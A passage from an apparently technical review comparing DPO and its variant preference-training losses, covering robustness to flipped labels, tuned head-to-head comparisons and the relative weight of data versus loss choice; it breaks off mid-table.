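A second test concerned a maternal health programme whose staff can phone only some of the mothers each week. Llama 3 8B had to turn instructions into a formula for choosing whom to call. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), by the same researchers, explains that labels are unreliable here because instructions such as favouring older people are vague, and an annotator can judge a formula only by the decisions it leads to. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons with the formulas in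 the data, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. With no labels flipped, the figures were 35.3%, 40.0% and 55.0%. Robustness can't explain why DPO-PRO did so much better with flipped labels than without, which suggests large random variation between runs.

### What flipped labels do to each loss

Nishimori and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of the simple losses. They trained Llama-3.2 3B for one pass on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, from the helpful-and-harmless dialogues. They flipped up to 40% of the labels at random and set robust DPO's assumed flip rate to the true rate. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers with reference answers.

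| Loss | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% | Dialogues, no flips | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% | 84.3% | 79.7% |
| Robust DPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% | 85.8% | 82.1% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, DPO lost only about 5 points. Giving Robust DPO the flip rate brought no improvement. The sigmoid loss lost 2.6 points on UltraFeedback, about half as much as DPO, but it was already 3 points ahead with the original labels. Some of that lead may come from errors already in the data, and some from using a beta of 0.1 for every method, which may suit one loss better than another. The ten random seeds behind each figure changed only the sampled answers, so they don't show how much the results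 vary between training runs.

A test on images shows that flips can do far more damage. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network to say which of two handwritten digits is larger, with 100 passes through 10,000 pairs. With 40% flips, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. A network trained on each pair 100 times can memorise its label, but has little chance to do so in one pass. The task also differs, but the results suggest that limiting the number of passes already protects a language model from much of the harm.

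Qu and colleagues, who proposed PACMR-DPO, found much larger differences between the losses. They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on Reddit summaries and on dialogues. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on equally noisy data. A score of 1 means a draw with DPO, 0 means losing every comparison and 2 means winning every one.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | 40% | Dialogues, 20% flips | 40% |
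|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.24 |

Conservative DPO and IPO, which both limit the margin, did worse than DPO in every setting, while robust DPO, which pushes it harder, did better in every setting. One would expect this pattern if DPO's beta were too large for the noisy data. Running DPO at a few smaller betas would show how much of robust DPO's lead remains. The experiment also supports the algebra for Dr. DPO. When Qu and colleagues weighted DPO's loss on each pair by $\sigma(m)$ alone, the scores were within 0.06 of Dr. DPO's in all six settings.

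Conservative DPO beat DPO in other tests. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, and trained two models. The win rates come from a GPT judge.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| IPO | 57.4% | 46.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust DPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6% | 52.5% |
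| Adaptive beta | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Across three studies with similar flip rates, conservative DPO did as well as DPO or slightly worse in one, much worse in another, and better in the third. Robust DPO beat DPO in two of the three, but not in the one where it certainly used the true flip rate. Dr. DPO beat DPO in both studies here that included it, so the case for discounting badly ranked pairs is somewhat stronger than the case for correcting every pair by the same formula.

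Sun and colleagues tested smaller amounts of noise on SimPO, with Mistral 7B. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, SimPO's win rate fell from 26.9% with no labels flipped to 24.9% with 10% flipped and 23.1% with 20%. With γ-PO, which varies the target, the win rate fell from 29.0% to 26.3% and 24.7%. γ-PO was ahead throughout, but it lost 4.3 points while SimPO lost 3.8, so its advantage isn't resistance to wrong labels. The version they call robust DPO lost the least, 3.0 points, and its win rate was 24.1% with 20% flipped.

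### Inferring which labels are wrong

Three methods from 2026 try to find the doubtful labels during training, without knowing the flip rate. PLC-DPO sorts pairs into three states. A correct label calls for the usual loss, a flipped label for the reversed loss, and a tie for a loss that is lowest at a margin of zero. The method gives each pair a weight for each state and mixes the losses:

$$q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big).$$

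Without the last term, this is conservative DPO with a different $\varepsilon$ for each pair. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half, training reverses the label. The weights depend on how the policy's margin compares with a running average. A margin far above the average counts as evidence for the label, one far below counts as evidence of a flip, and one near the average suggests a tie. Training begins as plain DPO because early margins contain little information.

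Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, with and without flipped labels, and measured win rates against models trained with DPO on the same data. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks.

| Method | Nectar, no flips | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, no flips | ORPO-mix, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| γ-PO | 47.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 68.7% |
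| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 69.5% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO are far ahead when the labels are noisy, while Dr. DPO has a small advantage. However, ROPO did very badly on one of the datasets without flipped labels, so a developer who overestimates the noise and uses ROPO could end up with a much worse model. The baselines used the settings from their own papers, with a shared learning rate and a shared beta of 0.01, so DPO was not tuned for the noise.

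PACMR-DPO learns the weights instead of using a fixed formula. A small network takes the difference and the sum of the two answers' scores and produces a weight for the pair. Qu and colleagues train this network by translating each prompt into Chinese and back. They reward weights that lead the policy to rank the two answers the same way for both versions of the prompt, which requires no correct labels. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the averages hardly differed, at 0.52 and 0.50, and PACMR-DPO did no better than Dr. DPO. A version that used some correct labels performed about as well overall, so the translation test seems a reasonable substitute for correct labels.

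Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT, weights individual tokens because a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning and a preferred one can contain mistakes. At each position, it compares the probabilities the policy assigns to the two answers' tokens, ranked within the batch, and gives the position less weight if the rejected answer's token ranks higher. The chosen settings keep every weight between 1.1 and 2.0, so no token counts for less than it does in DPO, and the typical effect is to multiply beta by about 1.5. A fair comparison would therefore use DPO with a beta 1.5 times larger.

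Zhu and colleagues also calculated that, when labels are flipped at random, discounting pairs should help once the policy's average $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen below the flip rate. At the start of training, $\sigma(-m)$ is one half, so discounting a pair removes more correct information than noise. With 20% flips, discounting begins to help at margins of around $\log 4$, which is also where conservative DPO stops increasing the margin. This supports PLC-DPO's delayed start. When Cho and colleagues removed both the delay and the rule that limits uncertain corrections, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%.

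### Errors that are not random

In almost all of these experiments, researchers flipped labels at random, regardless of what the answers contained. Real annotators are more likely to err when two answers are close in quality. Zhu and colleagues imitated this on the dialogues by making flips more likely where a reward model gave the two answers similar scores. DPO's win rate was 53.5%, the same as with 40% random flips, but the remedies helped less. Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 61.8% to 58.5%, and PORT's from 65.9% to 62.5%. Both still beat DPO by at least five points, so some of the benefit carries over to more realistic mistakes.

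Wrong labels are much harder to find when they are not random. Cho and colleagues measured how often PLC-DPO gives a flipped label a higher flip weight than a correct one, where guessing would score 50%. With 20% random flips, it scored 73%. When they flipped only labels on hard pairs, it scored 49%, and with 5% of such flips it scored 29%, meaning it usually gave the correct label the higher flip weight. The policy's margin is therefore a poor guide to wrong labels on hard pairs, where annotators are likely to make mistakes.

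PLC-DPO was better at recognising pairs without a clear winner. It won 58.3% of comparisons with DPO on the original UltraFeedback data, and 68.5% after Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated answers. On MultiPref, its average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they were split, and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The averages are in the right order, but the differences are too small to classify individual pairs.

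Systematic bias is even harder to correct. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to an older model's, whatever the quality. They argue that one-sided errors are equivalent to random ones, because a developer can shuffle the order of the two answers. But their theorem requires error rates below one half, and this annotator is wrong every time GPT-4 wrote the worse answer. Shuffling doesn't spread those errors over other pairs. The labels would look the same if GPT-4's answers were always better, so no loss function can correct them without outside evidence of quality.

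## Does any variant beat a well-tuned DPO?

Almost every DPO variant outperformed DPO in the paper that introduced it. Sceptics doubt that these results would hold in a fair comparison. Designers often tune their own method more thoroughly than DPO, as Meng and colleagues did with SimPO. They also choose the model, the data and the benchmark, and many train each model only once, so a win may be due to chance. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, sees a parallel in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that most variants of these networks did no better than the original when all were compared under the same conditions.

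The sceptics' strong claim is that the choice of loss hardly matters. A weaker claim is that some losses are worse than DPO but none is reliably better.

### Eight losses, tuned alike

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of tuned losses. They tested four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise ones (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning, or ASFT). ASFT is a close relative of ORPO. With $\bar p$ for an answer's typical token probability, its loss without the SFT term is

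$$-\log\bar p(y_w)-\log\big(1-\bar p(y_l)\big).$$

In each experiment, all training runs started from the same SFT model. Each loss was tried with at least six values of beta, usually with three or four learning rates, and the table shows its best result. GPT-4o compared summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates for Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, and the mathematics columns give average scores on six tests with checkable answers for Qwen2.5 models.

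| Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
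| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

A win rate of 91% on 500 posts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the summarization results show no clear difference between the losses, except perhaps for ASFT. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, DPO comes last of the four pairwise losses, but it trails the leader by only 1.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.8. The order also changes when each loss's three best settings are averaged, with ORPO falling from first of the four to last. In mathematics, DPO has the highest average at both model sizes, tied with ORPO at 14B.

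Beta made a much larger difference than the choice among good losses. The original ORPO and ASFT have no beta, which amounts to fixing it at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues let it vary, ASFT's win rate on summaries rose by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. The best beta for DPO also varied widely, from 0.1 for mathematics at 7B to 0.003 for AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, where the common setting of 0.1 would have been about 33 times the best value.

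The stages of training mattered too. In its original form, with no separate SFT stage, ORPO reached 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in a related test with the same 8B model. After a separate SFT stage, and without the SFT term in its loss, it reached 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. Keeping the SFT term after the separate stage gave only 13.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the term may be redundant, because the rest of ORPO's loss is ASFT's loss plus a correction:

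$$-\log\bar p(y_w)-\log\big(1-\bar p(y_l)\big)+\log\Big(\bar p(y_w)\big(1-\bar p(y_l)\big)+\bar p(y_l)\big(1-\bar p(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

The first term of ORPO's loss already trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. Much of the gap between ORPO and DPO in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from how people ran ORPO.

Tuning also shrank SimPO's lead. Meng and colleagues used the same two datasets with the slightly older Llama 3 8B and found SimPO 3.8 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points ahead on Arena-Hard. Here the leads are 0.8 and 2.5 points. The newer model probably raised both methods' scores, but that doesn't obviously explain why DPO gained more.

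Not all of the study's results support the strong claim. With Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%. That gap is well outside the margins of error of about 2 points, although differences in response length may explain some of it. The losses were also "tuned alike" only in a limited sense. SimPO was tried at only one learning rate in the 8B Llama experiment. For the instruction-following models, Gorbatovski and colleagues picked settings by their score on AlpacaEval 2 and then reported that score, which somewhat inflates the result for every loss. The standard errors account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

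### The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses

At 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, which used a different judge model, Kimi K2.5. To check whether this could be chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of splitting the eight losses into two groups of four. The actual split gives the largest difference in averages, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. At 3B, the pairwise losses took the top four places on two of the four measures but were ahead by only about 1.5 points, and on MT-Bench the groups were level.

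A difference of 5 points between groups of tuned losses is good evidence against the strong claim, but its cause is less certain. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on moving all of a prompt's scores together. In support, they found that the scores of the 8B pairwise models depended more on the prompt than those of the pointwise models, although the 3B results were mixed.

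The best settings fit this explanation poorly, at least for NCA, whose best beta at 8B was 0.0003. Suppose the preferred answer's log-ratio is $-100$ and the rejected answer's is $-600$. Leaving out the factor of beta in front, NCA then pushes the preferred answer up with a strength of 0.26 and the rejected one down with 0.23. These nearly cancel, as they would in a pairwise loss, so there is little pressure to move both scores together. But NCA's gradient barely fades at this beta. Its two pushes have hardly changed from 0.25 each at the start of training, whereas DPO's weight at its own best beta of 0.003 has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18. NCA may do worse because it keeps pushing on pairs that the policy has already separated.

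A cleaner test holds the score fixed and changes only the form of the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this in mathematics with AlphaPO's score and with the forward KL score from f-DPO:

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise form won all four times, but the pointwise loss was at a disadvantage. It is designed to push the preferred answer's score above zero, and that is impossible here because forward KL's score is always negative, as is AlphaPO's at the positive values of $\alpha$ that worked best.

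In the same table, forward KL trails DPO by 3 to 4 points even after its own search over beta, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that it learns too little. AlphaPO is level with SimPO at 14B and half a point ahead at 7B, so its additional setting helped little.

### Twenty variants on school mathematics

Li tested many more losses but took much less care with each. In the main experiment, Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each of 20 losses, using the model's own right and wrong attempts at GSM8K problems. Each run took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU. The table shows results for a selection of the losses, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

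| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – |
| EXO | 47.5% | 2.9 | −2.2 |
| Adaptive beta | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 |
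| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 |

After a correction for multiple tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, and puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size.

Li's result for SimPO is weak evidence about the method, however, because Li used a beta of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of at least 2. To reach the target margin at Li's settings, the average log-probability per token must differ by 5 between the two answers, so a typical token of the preferred answer must be about 150 times as likely as one of the rejected answer. At a beta of 2 and the same $\gamma$, the factor is 1.3. With Li's settings, the gradient therefore hardly shrinks as the gap between the answers grows,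 and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training moves the model. In the tuned comparison, SimPO's best beta was between 0.5 and 2 for summaries and instructions and 20 for mathematics, which is 200 times Li's value.

Li says the 20 variants ran at their published default settings, but SimPO did not. Some of the losses may also differ from the published ones. Li describes EXO as an exponentiated-gradient method and ODPO as online DPO, but those names usually refer to efficient exact optimization and DPO with an offset.

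The methods at the top of the table, ORPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO, have something in common that the significance tests don't show. All three act directly on the probability of the preferred answer. ORPO trains the model to imitate that answer, DPO-Positive penalises a fall in its probability, and Cal-DPO sets a target for it. Plain SFT on correct solutions did at least as well as any of them, scoring 54.4% in a separate set of runs. The preferred answers in this dataset are correct solutions, so keeping them likely is useful in itself, as Chen and colleagues argued for NCA.

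### What five runs can detect

A variant that is not significantly better than DPO may still be better. Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the 19 comparisons, so a p-value had to be below 0.0026. For ORPO, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{53.89-49.76}{\sqrt{0.60^2/5+2.27^2/5}}=\frac{4.13}{1.05}\approx 3.9.$$

This gives a p-value of 0.013, which would count as significant in a single comparison. Passing the corrected threshold would have required a $t$ of about 6, or a lead of over 6 points. The required $t$ is so high because nearly all the spread comes from DPO's five runs, and five runs give only a rough estimate of how much DPO varies.

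The same holds for the other variants. If both losses vary as much as DPO did, this test will detect a true difference four times out of five only if the difference is at least about 3.4 standard deviations, or 7.7 points. Li mistakenly claims the same power for differences of 0.8 standard deviations, which the test would detect about 2% of the time. The test could detect a large failure such as SimPO's, but it had little chance of detecting an improvement of 3 or 4 points, which is about as much as most designers claim for a new loss.

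A plain 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The true lead is probably in the lower part of that range, since ORPO is singled out here only because it came first of 19.

A fault in the seeding makes even these figures doubtful. Li found that the training program did not pass its random seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were identical, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times. In the 20-variant experiment, all five runs ended with the same loss value for 12 of the variants, yet the table reports a spread in accuracy for every variant. Identical models should give identical answers here, because the test always takes the most likely token. The paper doesn't explain where the spread comes from, so it's unclear what the p-values measure.

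Li then repaired the seeding and trained five methods three more times each. IPO scored 52.0%, 52.2% and 52.5%, while DPO scored 48.2%, 49.4% and 49.6%. Every IPO run beat every DPO run, by 3.2 points on average, and IPO had led by a similar margin in the faulty experiment. So a variant won in the best-controlled runs of a study known for finding no winners. These runs don't show that IPO beats a tuned DPO, because both losses used a beta of 0.1, which restrains the policy by different amounts under each.

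### A reversal that depends on the marking

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B, and Li warns that rankings from small models don't predict those from larger ones. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but trained all the weights in the main runs on smaller models. At 3B, Li found little difference between the two techniques.

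The reversal depends on how the test reads an answer, though. The strict rule accepts only answers in the expected format, and a flexible rule extracts a number from whatever the model wrote. These are the results at 7B:

| Method | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

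Under the flexible rule, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Even under the strict rule, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points on 1,319 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point. The 7B runs also used the faulty seeding. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. Formatting dominates the results at 3B, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

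The large differences on GSM8K also disappeared on other tests. At 1.5B parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where SimPO came second. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, a 0.5-point gap is too small to separate the methods. SimPO's poor result on GSM8K therefore did not reflect a general loss of mathematical ability.

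Model size also matters in the tuned comparison, but there the larger models show larger differences between groups of losses. The four pairwise losses led the four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 0.5 points at 3B and 5.1 points at 8B. In mathematics, the lead grew from 0.8 points at 7B to 1.5 at 14B. None of these comparisons goes beyond 14 billion parameters, far below the size of current frontier models.

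### Adding changes to DPO one at a time

The strongest case that a variant beats a well-tuned DPO comes from *RainbowPO*, in which Zhao and colleagues added changes to DPO separately and then together. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three passes on pairs of its own answers, labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B both judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers. The table shows DPO's length-controlled win rate and the effect of each change on it.

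| Change | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no change | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| Length normalisation | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Mixed reference model | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Target margin | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Rejection sampling of the pairs | +1.0 | +1.1 |

Contextual scaling multiplies each pair's margin by a measure of how uncertain the reference model is about the text. The mixed reference model is a compromise between the SFT model and SimPO's constant target. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8, so only the effects of length normalisation and the squared loss are large enough to distinguish from noise.

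The changes interact. Adding an SFT term to length-normalised DPO cost 4.4 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, while mixing the reference model, which had hurt plain DPO, now added 3.2. Contextual scaling added 3.1 points when it came last, although it had done nothing for DPO alone. A different warm-up for the learning rate, which has nothing to do with the loss, was worth 1.1 points. RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the mixed reference model and contextual scaling:

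| Method | One pass, GPT-4 Turbo | Three passes, GPT-4 Turbo | Three passes, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0% | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| SimPO | 48.0% | 48.4% | 60.9% |
| RainbowPO | 48.1% | 51.7% | 63.9% |

Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO further for the three-pass comparison, which makes it fairer than most. SimPO led DPO by 10 points after one pass, but half of that lead disappeared when DPO trained for longer, and nearly all the rest disappeared with the other judge. RainbowPO led DPO by 8.0 points with one judge and 3.8 with the other, which is probably a real gain on this benchmark. Removing length normalisation from RainbowPO lowered its performance the most.

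These results call for caution, however, because two teams' scores for the same loss can evidently differ by as much as one team's scores for two losses. Meng and colleagues used the same starting model, method of making pairs and benchmark as Zhao and colleagues, yet their DPO beat Zhao and colleagues' tuned DPO by 4.5 points, and their SimPO beat RainbowPO by 2. The greedy search for RainbowPO's settings was also guided by AlpacaEval 2, and nobody repeated the training with new seeds.

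A method's ranking can depend on whether the training pipeline was tuned. In a single untuned pipeline, ORPO scored 22.9% after one pass, the same as Llama 3 8B Instruct before any preference training. In the tuned comparison, it performed about as well as DPO.

### A large benchmark with an unusual DPO

By number of training runs, the largest comparison is that of Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They tested 17 algorithms, many of them from reinforcement learning, in more than 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each algorithm had three settings with about three values each. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared the best model from each search with the SFT model on 200 prompts:

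| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful-and-harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO appears to clearly outperform the other methods in the table that learn from preferences, but Spangher and colleagues didn't run it in the usual way. They ran it online, collecting new preferences during training, and mention no such change for the other methods. Their list of best settings also gives DPO a beta of 0 for summaries. With the standard loss, a beta of 0 makes every margin zero and the model learns nothing, so the setting must have meant something else in their program.

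GPO's result also suggests that the implementation mattered more than the loss. GPO, Tang and colleagues' general family of losses, includes DPO, yet it finished 20 points behind DPO on the dialogues. The test is also coarse. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time, which tends to hide real differences. The study shows that a search over a few settings doesn't make all methods perform equally well, but it can't settle how offline DPO compares with its variants.

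### Tests on unfamiliar material

All these comparisons test models on material similar to their training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, asked what happens when the material changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO and two reinforcement-learning methods. In one test, the models learned preferences from summaries of Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano compared their summaries with reference summaries. These are the Llama results, with the data for the SFT stage named first:

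| Training data | Test | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, then Reddit preferences | Reddit | 85.2% | 81.1% | 61.0% |
| Reddit, then Reddit preferences | News | 38.3% | 51.1% | 35.3% |
| Both, then Reddit preferences | News | 68.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| News, then Reddit preferences | News | 56.8% | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| News with a larger model's answers, both stages | News | 78.5% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

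DPO was best on Reddit, but KTO's performance dropped less when the test switched to news. When the SFT stage included some news, DPO led again, and when it used only news, the three losses tied. Changing the training data moved each loss's win rate on news by 32 to 47 points, while the largest gap between losses with the same data was 16 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a developer adapts the model to new material often matters more than the choice of objective.

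In the last row, the preferred answers came from a larger model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and found that this kind of training caused mode collapse, making a model's summaries of the same article very similar. Preference training also contributed little to the gain in win rate, since plain SFT on the larger model's answers scored 83.4%.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and some of its variants on 13 benchmarks covering a wide range of abilities, starting from a base model, an SFT model or an instruction-tuned model. No single loss was best overall. Their main findings were that preference training helped with mathematical problems but little with complex reasoning, that starting from an instruction-tuned model made answers more truthful, and that a fraction of the data often gave nearly the full benefit.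 Gorbatovski and colleagues object that the study kept beta fixed, and Li objects that it didn't repeat runs with different seeds.

### Where the studies agree

The next table shows how far four variants scored above or below DPO, in percentage points on each study's own test. Only the first two columns come from a broad search over settings for every loss.

| Variant | Gorbatovski, AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Gorbatovski, mathematics, 14B | Li, GSM8K, 1.5B | Li, GSM8K, 7B | Zhao, AlpacaEval 2, one pass |
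|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | +1.4 | −0.5 | +2.6 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| SimPO | +0.8 | −1.3 | −11.5 | +2.0 | +10.0 |
| ORPO | +1.4 | 0.0 | +4.1 | – | −15.0 |
| KTO | – | – | +0.7 | −3.6 | −2.3 |

No variant is ahead in every column. The gaps are at most 1.5 points in the tuned columns but reach 15 in the others.

| Study | Design | Tuning | Scale | Winner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
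| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8 losses on summaries, instructions and mathematics | At least 6 betas, up to 4 learning rates | 3B to 14B | No consistent winner among the pairwise losses | Settings chosen on the benchmark itself |
| Li | 20 losses with 5 runs each; fewer methods at 4 sizes | None | 0.5B to 7B | None significantly better than DPO at 1.5B; SimPO or DPO at 7B | Low power and faulty seeding |
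| Spangher and colleagues | 17 algorithms on 2 datasets | About 3 values for each of 3 settings | 2B | DPO, among the preference methods | DPO ran online |
| Zhao and colleagues | Changes to DPO, alone and combined | Greedy search | 8B | RainbowPO | One model and one benchmark |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 5 methods on 3 changes of domain | Varied the training data | 7B and 8B | Depends on the domain and the data | Few DPO variants |
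| Saeidi and colleagues | DPO and variants on 13 benchmarks | Fixed beta | 7B | No single winner | No repeated runs |

The studies support the sceptics' claim that no published loss reliably beats DPO across models and tasks, but they don't show that all losses perform equally well. The 8B comparison found that some losses were clearly worse than DPO even after tuning. Based on RainbowPO's tests, length normalisation is the best candidate for a real improvement, at least on AlpacaEval 2. Where the studies varied beta, the SFT stage or the length of training, those choices often changed a method's score by more than the gap between DPO and its best tuned rivals.

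## How the loss compares with data, sampling and developers' other choices

The loss is one of several choices that shape a trained model, and Li ranked it far below model size. Developers also choose which answers to compare, which models write them, and whether to collect new ones during training. Several studies have measured how much these choices matter.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

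Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate these effects in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2, and changed one part of the training at a time. The scores are averages over six categories of tests, including factual knowledge and safety.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 |
| DPO, worst of 14 datasets | 51.5 |
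| DPO, best of 14 datasets | 61.0 |
| PPO, same data as the best DPO model | 62.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model instead of a 13B one | 62.8 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of dataset moved the average score by 9.5 points, while switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points on the best dataset and 0.7 on average over five datasets. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback did better than 500,000 from StackExchange, which scored 57.8. Training on the worst dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, so part of the effect of data is that different people reward different things.

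Ivison and colleagues ranked data first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. For the algorithm, they compared only PPO and DPO, leaving out DPO's variants because earlier comparisons had found that the variants performed about equally well.

### The quality of the preferred answer

Ivison and colleagues also concluded that accurate judgments matter more than the quality of the answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) nearly reached the opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They took five answers of different quality to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 on different pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7% before this training.

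| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
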